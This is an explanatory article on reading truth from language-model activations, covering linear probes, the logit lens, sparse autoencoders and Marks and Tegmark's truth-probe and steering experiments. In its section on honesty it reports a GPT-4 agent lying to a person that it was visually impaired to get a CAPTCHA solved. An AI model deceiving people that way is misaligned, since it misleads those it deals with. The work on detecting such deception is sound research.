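# Linear Probes for Truth in Language Models, Compared with Learned Decompositions of Activations

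## Hidden states and three ways of reading them

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, revises those numbers over dozens of steps, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, try to recover properties of the text, such as whether it is true, from the intermediate numbers. The numbers a model computes for "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" may differ in some regular way from those for a true sentence, and a simple rule may be enough to detect the difference. The usual rule is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on sentences labeled true or false. In a newer approach, researchers first convert the numbers into a much larger set of learned coordinates, each meant to represent one concept, and then look there for differences between true and false sentences.

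Hidden states are of practical interest because a model's output can differ from what it seems to represent internally. Models output some falsehoods because they lack the relevant information. In other cases, according to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), models "apparently know that statements are false but generate them anyway". The paper cites a finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that assistants output more falsehoods when the prompt contains the biography of a less-educated user. These two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart from the output alone. A trustworthy reading of the internal state would help, especially on questions where the person checking does not know the answer either.

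### From text to activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In its largest version, each token becomes a vector of 1,600 numbers that passes through 48 layers, each of which returns another vector of the same length. The blogger nostalgebraist gives this account in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*.

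A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector going into layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. In each layer, an attention step moves information between the streams of different positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

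An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A ten-token sentence in the largest GPT-2 yields 480 activations, containing 768,000 numbers in total, and a truth probe typically takes just one activation as input. The choice of position matters because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the sentence above, the activation at "Denver" does not depend on "Vietnam", so a probe at that position could not tell whether the sentence is true. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) probes the last token because its activation can draw on all of the relevant text.

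Marks and Tegmark found more direct evidence for reading at the end of the statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a prompt containing two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored all the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, swapping in one stored activation at a time, and measured how far each swap pushed the model from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. Swaps had a large effect at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The remaining effect was at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the activations there store whether the whole statement is true, and they trained their probes on the activation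 at the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family showed this pattern for statements about cities but not for statements translating Spanish words.

### Fixed readouts and the logit lens

A readout is any rule that turns an activation into an answer. The crudest readouts involve no learning from labelled examples, and the simplest of these is to look at a single coordinate. That works when one coordinate tracks one concept, which seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to track one concept, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged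 (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

A more useful fixed readout borrows the model's own output matrix. The matrix normally applies to the final layer, but vectors at every layer have the same length, so nothing prevents its use earlier. Nostalgebraist named this the logit lens. In symbols,

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model always applies before it. The result is a next-token prediction as it would stand if the remaining layers added nothing. Partway through GPT-2, for example, the lens completes "We train GPT-3, an aut" with "oreceptor", and only later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". Nostalgebraist's explanation for why this works at all is that layers add small changes to a shared stream, which tends to keep the vectors in a common format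 from one layer to the next.

That shared format is only approximate. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for several model families. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favors some vocabulary items, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models that differ 75-fold in size are only 0.0068 bits apart. The logit lens works worst in early layers, which is partly why *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, analyzes only the last ten layers.

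Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, requires training but no human labels. For each layer, they learn a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and apply the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. The training target is the model's own final prediction. They regard this as a safeguard, since it does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model has not learned.

The logit lens has a limitation for studying truth that better calibration would not fix. It reads next-token predictions, and the token after a full stop usually starts another sentence, so a verdict on the statement appears only if the prompt sets one up. In the Chicago experiment, the prompt ends with "This statement is:", and applying the output matrix to the influential activations at the end did bring tokens like "true" and "TRUE" to the top. With other prompts, the most probable continuation can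 be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks France as the most probable country.

### Linear probes

A linear probe drops the output matrix and learns its own weights from labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a vector with one weight per coordinate of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space. The probe registers how far an activation lies along that direction and is blind to movement at right angles to it. Most researchers find $w$ by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to give the labelled examples the highest possible probability. A mass-mean probe skips the optimization and takes the difference between the average true activation and the average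 false one.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

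That result is possible even though a layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer before it, because a linear probe measures only whether information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio compare this to a person who sees a picture of a lion and must decide whether to run. The photograph is useful to that person and a raw dump of the image file is not, though the dump may contain more information. When a probe fails, the information may still be there in some other form.

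### Why a weighted sum might be enough

Researchers expect truth to show up along a direction because of the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input that one might want to measure. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give each feature $i$ a direction $W_i$. If several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \cdots$. The hypothesis covers only this step from feature strengths to vector, and working out from the text whether a feature is present can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

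The hypothesis is hard to test when stated this loosely. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are linear. They propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

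A probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. The survey gives the example of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying the stone on a square as black or white, but 99% when classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Similarly, a truth probe could perform poorly because its designers guessed wrong about which truth-like property the model represents.

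Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being linearly decodable and the model using it. Probes and lenses can show only that a feature is decodable. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activation and observing the output. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, pairs its logit-lens readings with interventions for this reason.

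### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 of them at right angles to one another. Models appear to need many more. The 2022 toy-model paper shows how they might fit more in, using tiny networks that must represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features are usually active, the network keeps only the two most important. When each feature is rarely active, the network stores additional ones along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

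A learned decomposition tries to undo the overlap. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that converts an activation into a longer vector, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The matrix $W_e$ and constant $b_e$ make up the encoder, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each latent owns one column of the decoder matrix $W_d$, a direction in the original space, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is a fixed offset $b_d$ plus a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active. Training minimizes

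$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

over a great many activations. The squared error forces the code to preserve the activation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, describes it as what stops the encoder from inventing labels that have nothing to do with the original vector. The other term charges for every unit of latent activity, and so discourages codes that spread each activation thinly over many latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

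Two groups brought the method to language models at about the same time in 2023: Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The Anthropic group trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels for truth or anything else, so it may or may not learn a latent that tracks truth. Finding out requires labelled data and another readout. Kantamneni and colleagues rank the latents by how much their average activity differs between the two classes, keep the highest-ranked ones (16 or 128 in most of their experiments), and train an ordinary logistic regression on those. The decomposition approach therefore still uses labels, but only after the SAE is trained, and it fits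 the classifier to the latents instead of the hidden states.

### One activation, read three ways

A made-up example with small numbers shows the differences. Suppose we prompt a model to judge whether a statement is true, its vocabulary has only two tokens, TRUE and FALSE, and its activation at a middle layer is $h = (3, 1, 2)$.

One fixed readout is the first coordinate, 3, which means little without an independent reason to care about that coordinate. Another is the logit lens, which first applies LayerNorm, subtracting the mean (2) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.816) to give $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$. If the output matrix uses the first of these numbers as the logit for TRUE and the second as the logit for FALSE, softmax gives TRUE a probability of 92%.

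Now suppose that training on labelled statements has produced a probe with $w = (1, 0, -2)$ and $b = -1$. Its score is $3 + 0 - 4 - 1 = -2$, and $\sigma(-2)$ is about 0.12, so the probe classifies the statement as false. The two results differ because the output matrix gives the third coordinate no weight, while training on the labels led the probe to weight it heavily. A real model in this position would be on course to output TRUE for a statement that the probe classifies as false. Cases like this motivate research on truth probes.

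For the SAE, take four latents, one more than there are dimensions, with

$$W_e = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_d = (0, 1, -2)$$

and every entry of $b_e$ equal to $-0.5$. Subtracting the offset gives $h - b_d = (3, 0, 4)$. Multiplying by $W_e$ gives $(-1, 0, -2, 5)$, adding $b_e$ gives $(-1.5, -0.5, -2.5, 4.5)$, and ReLU leaves $z = (0, 0, 0, 4.5)$. Only the fourth latent is active. If its decoder direction is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the rebuilt activation is $(2.7, 1, 1.6)$, close to the original but not equal to it.

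The sparsity penalty causes this mismatch by favoring a smaller latent. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75$. Raising the latent to 5 would reconstruct $h$ perfectly but increase the loss to 5. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this systematic underestimate shrinkage and present a variant of the SAE designed to remove it.

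The SAE latents alone do not classify the statement as true or false. If labelled data showed that the fourth latent was active mostly on false statements, a readout such as $2 - z_4$ would give $-2.5$ and agree with the probe. If the SAE had failed to capture the relevant direction at all, no readout on $z$ could recover it, though a probe on $h$ still might.

### Measuring whether a readout works

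Accuracy, the share of examples that a readout classifies correctly, depends on the cutoff between true and false. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no cutoff because it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. A probe with a perfect AUROC can still classify badly if its cutoff is in the wrong place, so AUROC can overstate how well a probe would work as an alarm with a fixed threshold.

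The choice of test data usually matters more than the choice of metric. A probe tested on new examples from the same template as its training set can succeed by tracking anything that correlates with truth in that template. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe that detected only plausible wording would score well. It would do badly on the negated versions, where the correlation is −0.63. Out-of-distribution tests aim to break such correlations by using data that differs in kind from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, changed the language of some prompts and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others.

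### Statement truth, answer correctness and honesty

Across papers, "truth probes" are trained on at least three kinds of label, and a good score on one kind does not guarantee a good score on another.

*Statement truth* is a property of a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false even if a user typed it and the model has not output anything yet. Marks and Tegmark use only this label and only simple, uncontroversial sentences.

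*Answer correctness* is a property of a model's answer to a question. If the model answers "France" to "What country is Paris in?", the label is "correct". In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict this label for six models from activations at the first token of the answer, before the model had generated the rest. They report about 75% accuracy. On one of their two question sets, always guessing the more common outcome would have scored between 57% and 74%, depending on the model, so the gain is large for some models and slight for others. Their classifiers were random forests, which are not linear.

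*Honesty* concerns how a model's outputs relate to its internal representations. Marks and Tegmark cite a case from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which an agent built on the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The agent's scratchpad contained the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot". Without the scratchpad, it would have been much harder to justify calling the claim a lie, because a lie and a sincere mistake can have identical wording.

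A model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance is incorrect but not dishonest. If a user writes "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in?" and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", the answer is false, but the model has done what the user asked. Marks and Tegmark classify this example as compliance and exclude it from their study.

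## Training a truth probe on simple factual statements

Statement truth is the easiest of the three kinds of label to control, because researchers can write the statements themselves. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark wrote simple true and false sentences, took one activation from each, fitted a linear probe to most of them, and tested it on the rest and on other topics. Several later papers build on their method and data. They studied only LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that the larger ones represent truth along a direction. Other researchers have since tried similar probes at other layers, on other tasks and in other models, and their results narrow that conclusion. The study is still a good example, partly because it compares two ways of fitting a probe. The resulting probes classify statements about equally well but have very different effects when used to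 steer the model.

### Writing the statements

The first dataset consists of sentences like "The city of Baghdad is in China". Marks and Tegmark took a list of world cities, kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants, and dropped city-states and any city that shares its name with another. They wrote one true and one false sentence for each remaining city, choosing the country in the false sentence at random with a probability equal to its share of the true sentences. China has many large cities, so drawing countries evenly would have made most sentences ending in "China" true, and a probe could have scored well just by detecting the word.

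A second dataset has sentences of the form "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (it means "chair"). Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the list by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation. A third compares numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". It uses every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 sentences. A matching set replaces "larger" with "smaller". The range is narrow because the size of the numbers would otherwise have dominated the plots. In LLaMA-13B's activations, the gap between one and ten is much wider than the gap between fifty and sixty.

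Each dataset has a fixed template and topic, so little varies within it apart from truth, while almost everything varies between datasets. Some datasets also vary the sentence structure by negating the city and translation sentences with "not" or joining pairs of city sentences with "and" or "or". In the "and" pairs, each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so the whole sentence is true half the time. Three messier datasets come from earlier papers and include claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

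Another dataset, *likely*, is a control for the possibility that truth probes detect probable text rather than truth. It contains 10,000 nonfactual passages generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. A probe trained on it learns to distinguish probable from improbable text.

The models very likely know whether each curated statement is true, which keeps gaps in their knowledge from confounding the results. But as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, this also means the data cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed or verifiable.

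### Choosing a token and a layer

In the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto, Marks and Tegmark scored each swap by $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ and found influential activations at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Of these, they took the one in the latest layer, which in LLaMA-2-13B is at the full stop in layer 15. The last word was a worse choice because activations there sometimes clustered by word, with all the sentences ending in "China" together whether true or false.

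The probe data came from running each statement through the model alone, without the examples or the words "This statement is:", so the model was not prompted to judge the statement. That would make a successful probe more interesting, but the evidence for the chosen position comes from prompts unlike those used to produce the training data.

They found that their plots looked much the same over a wide band of middle layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested the choice of layer more thoroughly in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, training a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models on data that included the city sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the city probe was almost perfect on held-out city sentences from layer 4 onwards. But probes from the early layers pointed in quite different directions from later ones and failed on sentences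 containing "not", whereas the late-layer probes resembled one another. True and false arithmetic statements became separable only in later layers, and adding an instruction to judge correctness changed the probe's direction. So a near-perfect score on the training template is weak evidence that a layer is a good choice, and a conclusion from layer 15 of one model may not hold for other layers or models.

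### Centring, splitting and fitting

Before fitting the probe, Marks and Tegmark centre each dataset's activations by subtracting their mean. If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, the midpoint between the two class averages is then zero, so the probe needs no constant and only has to learn the direction $w$. Centring also helps a probe move between topics. All translation sentences share a template, which shifts their activations in the same way, and without centring that shift could push every score to one side of the cutoff. However, centring a new dataset this way requires a batch of statements with a roughly even mix of true and false. A monitor that reads one statement at a time would need another way to set the cutoff.

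They fit each probe on a random 80% of its training dataset. They then test it on the remaining 20%, which follows the same template, and on the whole of every other dataset.

Logistic regression chooses $w$ to minimize

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(w\cdot h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $h_i$ is the centred activation for statement $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A statement that the probe labels correctly with 99% confidence adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one that it labels wrongly with 99% confidence adds about 4.6. The optimizer therefore adjusts $w$ mainly in response to statements near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

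With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ as the average true and false activations, the mass-mean probe is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h)$$

A corrected version takes account of how the activations spread out around those averages:

$$p_{\text{iid}}(h) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting $\mu^+$ from the true ones and $\mu^-$ from the false ones. It measures how much the activations vary in each direction for reasons other than truth. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions with a lot of this variation and stretches those with little. This version is labeled "iid" (independent and identically distributed) because it suits test data of the same kind as the training data. Statisticians call the method linear discriminant analysis, and it dates to Ronald Fisher's work in 1936.

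The two formulas also connect mass-mean probing to logistic regression. Suppose that true and false activations follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The log-odds that a statement with activation $h$ is true are then $2\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$. Since $\theta = 2\mu$, the corrected probe gives the exact probability. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, given unlimited data of this kind, converges to the same direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, so it differs from a plain mass-mean probe only by the inverse covariance.

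### Why the best classifier is not the feature's direction

A two-dimensional example shows how large that difference can be. Let truth shift the activation by $(1, 0)$ for true statements and $(-1, 0)$ for false ones. Let a second feature, unrelated to truth, vary along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ with variance 4. This could be how formal the sentence is, and it overlaps with the truth direction because the two are not at right angles. Finally, add noise of variance 0.1 in every direction. The covariance around the class averages is

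$$\Sigma = 4\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.54 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 2.66\end{pmatrix}$$

The nuisance feature averages out within each class, so the mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which is exactly the truth direction. But it is a mediocre classifier. The class averages along $(1, 0)$ are 1 and −1, and each class has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.54} \approx 1.24$, so only about 79% of statements fall on the correct side of zero.

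The corrected direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(1,0)$. Scaled to length 1, it is about $(0.81, -0.59)$, which is about 36 degrees from the truth direction and almost at right angles to the nuisance direction. Along the corrected direction, the class averages are slightly closer together, at 0.81 and −0.81, but the standard deviation falls to 0.32, so the accuracy rises to about 99.5%.

A true statement whose nuisance feature is one standard deviation below average has activation $(1,0) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.2, -1.6)$. The mean-difference probe uses only the first coordinate, −0.2, so it classifies the statement as false. The corrected probe scores it $0.81 \times (-0.2) + 0.59 \times 1.6 \approx 0.78$ and classifies it as true. It uses the second coordinate, which carries no information about truth, to estimate the nuisance and subtract it. Logistic regression also tilts $w$ away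 from the overlapping feature, because this correction reduces the loss.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on a channel with no signal as on the channel that carries it. They warn that a surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place. They recommend multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data to get a pattern that shows where the signal is. For the weights $(0.81, -0.59)$ in the example above, multiplying by $\Sigma$ gives a multiple of $(1, 0)$.

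The gap can be wider in real models than in this example. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 logistic probes on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each probe predicts whether copying an activation from a step-by-step solution into a direct-answer prompt makes the model answer correctly, not whether a statement is true. They compared vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Multiplying the probe weights by the covariance, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, gave vectors almost identical to the mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights themselves had median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with those vectors. The weights were also less stable than the mean differences. When the researchers refitted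 each probe on different subsets of the questions, the two least similar sets of weights had a median cosine of about 0.83, against 0.99 for the mean differences.

In other data, logistic regression and the mean difference give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between the two directions of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models. For honesty, they are 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlap more. The first step of logistic regression helps explain this agreement. With balanced classes, the gradient of the loss at $w = 0$ is $-\tfrac{1}{4}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, so the first step goes exactly along the mean difference. Later steps rotate the direction away from it only as they cancel correlated variation. A strong penalty on large weights, or early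 stopping, keeps the rotation small, so two papers that both use logistic regression can report noticeably different directions if these settings differ.

The tilt helps when the only goal is to classify data similar to the training data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of truth probe on an 80/20 split and found that logistic regression and a support vector machine, another linear classifier, were the most accurate. Mass-mean probes did reasonably well, and small nonlinear networks did worse than the best linear probes.

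The tilt can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. If the test statements vary along $(0.6, -0.8)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$, with everything else unchanged, the plain mean-difference probe still scores 79%. The corrected probe, which was tilted away from the old nuisance direction, is now tilted toward the new one, and its accuracy falls from 99.5% to about 66%. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the test data come from the training dataset, and use the plain version otherwise.

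### Transfer to other topics

For LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the probes transferred well. In the most striking case, probes trained on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. This held for every fitting method Marks and Tegmark tried, including the unsupervised method contrast-consistent search. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so it is hard to see what surface feature the probes could be using. Mass-mean probes did worse than the others on the 7B model and about as well on the larger two. An unexplained exception was a mass-mean probe for the 70B model, which transferred poorly after training on cities and their negations.

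The plots also differed with model size. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for statements using "larger" and statements using "smaller". In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent something more specific than truth, such as how closely two things are associated, which correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another.

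This idea explains why training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. If association is higher in the true sentences than in the false ones in one set, and lower in the opposite set, it adds opposite amounts to the two mean differences, which cancel when the sets are pooled. Truth adds the same amount to both, so its contribution remains. For the city data, most of the gain was on negated translations, so the probe may only have learned to handle "not". The number data also showed a gain, even though those sentences don't resemble the test sets.

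The *likely* control tests whether the probes only detect probable text. Probes trained on *likely* did well on the Spanish translations, where the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability under LLaMA-2-70B is 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated translations (−0.89). Probes trained on true and false statements did better on average, so they must be detecting something besides how probable the text is. They could still be detecting something else that correlates with truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

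Researchers disagree about how far this transfer extends. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained logistic truth probes on several tasks and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred badly. The transfer failures count against a single probe that works on every task. The low cosines are weaker evidence about the models, because logistic weights reflect each dataset's nuisance features as well as truth. In the two-dimensional example, the dataset with nuisance along $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives the probe direction $(0.81, -0.59)$, and the one with nuisance along $(0.6, -0.8)$ gives $(0.81, 0.59)$. The cosine between these directions is about 0.31, although truth lies along $(1, 0)$ in both datasets. Comparing mean differences would avoid this problem.

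### Steering and the normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect. They added each probe's direction to the activations and checked whether the model changed its true-or-false answer. The prompt contained two translations labelled true or false, then a third followed by "This statement is:", and they added the direction at the end of the third statement. Most of the probes had not been trained on translations.

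They set the size of the shift by the probe's own standard: adding $\theta$ to the average false activation must give it the same score as the average true activation. To measure the effect, write $PD$ for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, with $PD^+$ as the average over true statements and $PD^-$ as the average over false ones. If $PD^-_*$ is the average over false statements after the shift, the normalized indirect effect (NIE) is

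$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

An NIE of 0 means that the shift had no effect. An NIE of 1 means that the model labels the shifted false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true statements. If $PD$ averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false ones to 0.3, the NIE is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The true-to-false version subtracts $\theta$ from true statements and swaps the roles of the two classes.

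| Training data | Probe | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
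| "Larger" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| *Likely* | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| *Likely* | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction from cities nearly reverses the 13B model's true/false outputs on Spanish words, with NIEs of 0.77 and 0.90. The logistic direction from the same data has NIEs of just 0.13 and 0.19, although the two directions classify the translations with very similar accuracy. Across the four truth-labelled training sets, mass-mean NIEs are higher than logistic ones by an average of 0.48 in the 13B model. The average gap is just 0.04 in the 70B model, where logistic regression has the higher NIE in two of the eight comparisons.

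Two findings complicate the result, and Marks and Tegmark explain neither. Mass-mean directions from *likely* steered the 13B model well, with NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54, although probes trained on that data do not classify truth reliably. The test statements come from the dataset where truth and plausibility correlate at 0.95, so steering towards plausibility could easily look like steering towards truth. Also, training on both "larger" and "smaller" statements, rather than "larger" alone, made the probes more accurate on translations but cut the mass-mean NIE in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

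The rule for sizing the shift may also favour mass-mean probes. It sets the length of the logistic shift to the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the logistic direction and the mean difference. At a cosine of 0.3, the logistic shift would be less than a third as long as the mean difference. Logistic regression may therefore perform worse partly because its shift is shorter, rather than because its direction is worse.

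### Inference-time intervention

The earlier *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is relevant here because it tuned the strength of the intervention separately for each direction. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to catch common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers, for a total of 5,918 question–answer pairs. The label records whether a supplied answer is true, which is close to statement truth, but the goal was to make the model's own answers more truthful.

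Li and colleagues probed attention heads instead of the residual stream. A head is one of the parallel units within an attention step, and each adds its output to the stream. They ran every question–answer pair through LLaMA-7B, stored each head's output at the last token, and trained one logistic probe per head on four fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, the probes for many heads were no more accurate than chance, while the best, for a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. A single probe on all the heads together was only slightly more accurate, at 84.4%.

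To steer, they ranked the heads by probe accuracy, kept the top 48 or so, and changed each selected head's output $a$ to

$$a + \alpha\,\tau\,\theta$$

at every token the model generated. Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers for truth and for informativeness, and the product of the two scores guards against a model that answers "I have no comment" to everything.

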